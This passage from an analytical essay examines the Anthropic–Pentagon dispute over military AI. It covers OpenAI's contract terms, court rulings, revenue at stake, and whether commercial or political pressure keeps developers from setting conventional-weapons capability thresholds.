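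| Other automated decisions | No separate exception | No high-stakes decisions where the same authorities require human approval |
| Enforcement | By contract only; Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts | OpenAI runs the model in the cloud with its own safety software, and OpenAI staff with security clearances take part |

The two positions on surveillance ended up fairly close. Amodei had objected that the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. The first version of OpenAI's agreement didn't mention purchased data, but the company and the Pentagon added wording about it on 2 March. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, could not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

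The weapons clause is weaker than OpenAI's summary, in which the company promises that nobody will use its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The contract forbids this only where a rule already requires human control. The Pentagon writes its own directive on autonomous weapons, and the directive does not ban them. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes could not loosen it. But the quoted text gives the directive's date in the passage on testing and gives no date in the passage on policies that require human control.

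OpenAI relies more on the technical arrangement. It supplies its models only through the cloud, and it argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself. Cloud-only access is an obstacle for a missile that loses contact with its base, but less of one for a drone with a reliable data link. Still, a company that runs the model can detect and block some forbidden uses, whereas Anthropic had to trust its customer to avoid them.

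Much less is public about the terms Google and xAI accepted. Hegseth's January order applied to any contract for AI services, so new agreements with either company should contain the "any lawful use" clause. They may also contain conditions like OpenAI's. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised Anthropic's concerns, but he was negotiating at the time, so this is not strong evidence of what those vendors had signed.

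OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms and told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. But whatever OpenAI's motives, the Pentagon found a replacement the day after Anthropic refused. A developer considering a limit on military work has good reason to expect that it would be replaced just as quickly.

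The Decoder asked why the Pentagon had accepted from OpenAI the kind of restrictions it rejected from Anthropic. One reason may be that OpenAI accepted all lawful uses as the starting point. Its agreement mostly ties its conditions to existing rules, so the government largely decides what those conditions mean. Anthropic wanted to forbid some uses that the law allows.

### Were the restrictions too narrow or too vague?

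Critics on the government's side argued that a commander who can't tell whether a planned operation breaks the supplier's terms can't safely depend on the model. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, faults Lin for giving too little weight to what happens when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". Michael gave two examples of this uncertainty. He claimed that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the bans. He also said an executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January.

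Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in military operations beyond its usage policy in the first episode. Anthropic suggested that the second was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei calls the bans "two narrow exceptions" that concern broad areas of use, and accepts that operational decisions belong to the military.

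This is a better answer to the charge that Anthropic wanted a veto over particular missions than to the charge of vagueness. Amodei defines fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" when selecting and engaging targets. If a model proposes 1,000 targets in a ten-hour shift and an officer must approve each one, the officer has 36 seconds per target. The ban presumably doesn't apply because someone is in the loop, but the officer can do little more than trust the model. Shoker's complaint that usage policies are vague by design applies here, since Anthropic's public wording doesn't specify how much the person has to do.

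The wording also leaves out most of what armies now do with AI. Anthropic lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the military uses of Claude that it supports. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department did not want to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, the uses Anthropic wanted to ban, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If he was right, the limits Anthropic was defending did not rule out anything the Pentagon planned to buy.

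The dispute fits the idea that companies accept limits that cost them little in sales. In June 2024, when Anthropic first let selected agencies use Claude for intelligence work, it kept its ban on using Claude to design weapons. By March 2026, Amodei described surveillance and full autonomy as the company's only concerns, so it was no longer insisting on a ban on helping the Pentagon design missiles. Anthropic appears to have been willing to give up some of the restrictions closest to military uplift.

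Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons also works in almost the opposite way to a capability threshold. Amodei's main objection is unreliability, and he offered to work with the Pentagon on reducing it. Better models would therefore weaken the case for the ban, although he also wants oversight that doesn't exist yet. A threshold for military uplift would add safeguards as models became more capable, and winning the dispute with the Pentagon would not have brought Anthropic closer to having one.

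### How much money was at stake

Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing of November 2026. The Pentagon award's full $200 million equals about 14% of the first figure and 1.2% of the second. But this compares two years of possible income with three months of actual income. Spread evenly over eight quarters, the award comes to at most $25 million a quarter:

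25 ÷ 1,400 ≈ 1.8% of revenue in the third quarter of 2025

25 ÷ 17,000 ≈ 0.15% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026

Even these percentages are upper limits for the award, because they are based on its ceiling and Anthropic may have been paid less. But they leave out what Anthropic earned through Palantir and other contractors, so its total defence business may have been larger.

The direct income matters even less to Google. Its parent company, Alphabet, reported revenue of about $350 billion for 2024, so $100 million a year would be roughly 0.03% of that. Current income from these awards is too small to be a convincing reason for either company to distort its safety framework. Hopes of much larger contracts later, or of influence in Washington, would be a more convincing reason.

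Anthropic had already given up revenue on national security grounds. Amodei writes that it lost "several hundred million dollars" by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, which is probably more than the whole Pentagon award. The figure is the company's own. The decision was also in line with American policy, so it shows that Anthropic was willing to lose money, but not that it was willing to defy the government.

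The punishment put far more money at risk than the award was worth. Anthropic told Lin's court that, if the full measures took effect, it would lose 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers connected with the Pentagon, and its total 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means at least $2 billion, the threatened loss was at least twenty times the award's maximum value per year. Anthropic gave this estimate while trying to persuade a judge that it faced serious harm, and the injunction stopped most of the measures before anyone could check the figures. But more than a hundred enterprise customers did contact Anthropic with concerns about the government's actions, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration.

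Anthropic repeats the warning to investors in its share-sale prospectus. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) quotes its statement that the company "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions". *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) adds that some customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection. Neither article gives a figure for Anthropic's sales to the government. A prospectus has to describe what could go wrong, so these warnings aren't evidence that the losses have happened. Anthropic's total revenue grew about twelvefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

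Refusing also brought some commercial benefit. The Decoder reported that users rallied behind Anthropic and pushed the Claude app past ChatGPT to first place in the App Store, and that the backlash pressured OpenAI into publishing its contract details. A company that sells itself as careful might lose customers and staff by giving in, so Anthropic's managers may have expected refusal to help the business. But when Amodei refused, he knew that Hegseth was threatening to cut the company off from every firm that worked with the Pentagon, and he could hardly have counted on downloads to make up for that loss. Even if he expected Hegseth to back down, he was taking a serious financial risk to keep the two bans.

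The episode therefore counts against the simplest commercial explanation, that a developer will drop any safety limit that costs it military sales. It doesn't rule out commercial influence, because Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the same negotiations. Dropping a restriction under pressure is also different from writing a new threshold that no one has asked for.

### A lost sale or a punishment

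Commercial incentive and political pressure both made it costly for Anthropic to refuse, but they are different things. A customer that dislikes a company's terms can buy elsewhere, and the fear of losing that customer is a commercial incentive. Political pressure comes from powers that ordinary customers don't have, such as banning other firms from dealing with the company or forcing it to supply its product. The expected cost of refusing has a part for each:

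cost of refusing = income from the contract + chance of punishment × income lost elsewhere

If the contract is worth $100 million a year and punishment would cost a company $2 billion in other income, the expected loss from punishment equals the value of the contract when the chance of punishment is 5%. Above 5%, the threat of punishment is a stronger incentive than the sale. After Hegseth's ultimatum, the chance was surely much higher than that for Anthropic, and it may have been above 5% even for a rival that was only watching.

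Several facts suggest political pressure. Trump's order covered agencies with no role in fighting wars, including the Treasury and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Hegseth's announcement applied to business unrelated to the military. Before the break, an official had promised to make Anthropic "pay a price", according to Scientific American. Michael tried to close a deal the day after the designation, which he probably would not have done if the Pentagon had feared sabotage. Lin also notes that the government later discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model in several sensitive areas.

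The judges disagreed on how much of this was political. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance", which would make the dispute mainly a punishment for speech. The appeals court majority found that the Pentagon excluded Claude because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of its views on regulating AI. That looks more like an ordinary purchasing decision. Both courts could be partly right, since they were reviewing different measures. But even on the majority's reading, the Pentagon went beyond ending its own purchases and also kept its contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

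The government can also stop a developer's sales everywhere, at least for a time, without being a major customer. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers until the department lifted the restrictions. The government's stated concern involved advanced cyber abilities, so the restrictions were not obviously connected to the Pentagon dispute.

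CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by a technology trade association, argues that the ruling creates uncertainty for contractors generally. Henderson warned in her dissent that any company replacing Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated. Google sells cloud services to the Pentagon under a contract much larger than its 2025 AI award, so it could lose more from being designated than from losing the award.

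### Pressure on a weapons threshold

Timing helps distinguish fear of punishment from hope of military sales as explanations for the missing thresholds. Lin found no mention in the record of Anthropic as a supply chain risk until the dispute had become public in early 2026. Fear of this kind of punishment therefore can't explain why the 2023 and 2024 frameworks and the 2025 revisions left out conventional weapons. Hope of military sales could in principle explain these omissions.

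The two have been harder to tell apart since February 2026, because both would discourage a developer from setting limits on military uplift. Anthropic should be the best test. If current defence income had been the main obstacle, losing it should have made the company freer to adopt a threshold. Anthropic published its tests of drone guidance and targeting in September 2026, while it was still in court with the Pentagon, and it added filters against weapons development. But the July version of its framework, from more than four months after the break, still has no conventional-weapons threshold.

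This doesn't rule out a commercial motive, because Anthropic wanted the work throughout. Amodei wrote in February that the company's "strong preference" was to keep serving the Pentagon, and in March he offered to supply its models at nominal cost during the transition. A company hoping to win back a customer has some of the same reasons for caution as one trying to keep a customer. But the September tests count against the idea that Anthropic was avoiding any public link between its models and conventional weapons, whether to protect future sales or to avoid further punishment.

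The appeals court's ruling may make developers more cautious. If training a new version of Claude can count as manipulation regardless of motive, so could training a model to refuse some weapons work after it reaches a threshold. A developer that applied such refusals to the Pentagon's version might be designated as Anthropic was. This risk would not arise if the developer exempted the armed forces from the safeguards or only measured what its models can do. The ruling is therefore a reason to be careful about restricting the Pentagon, but not to leave military uplift unmeasured or to have no threshold for everyone else.
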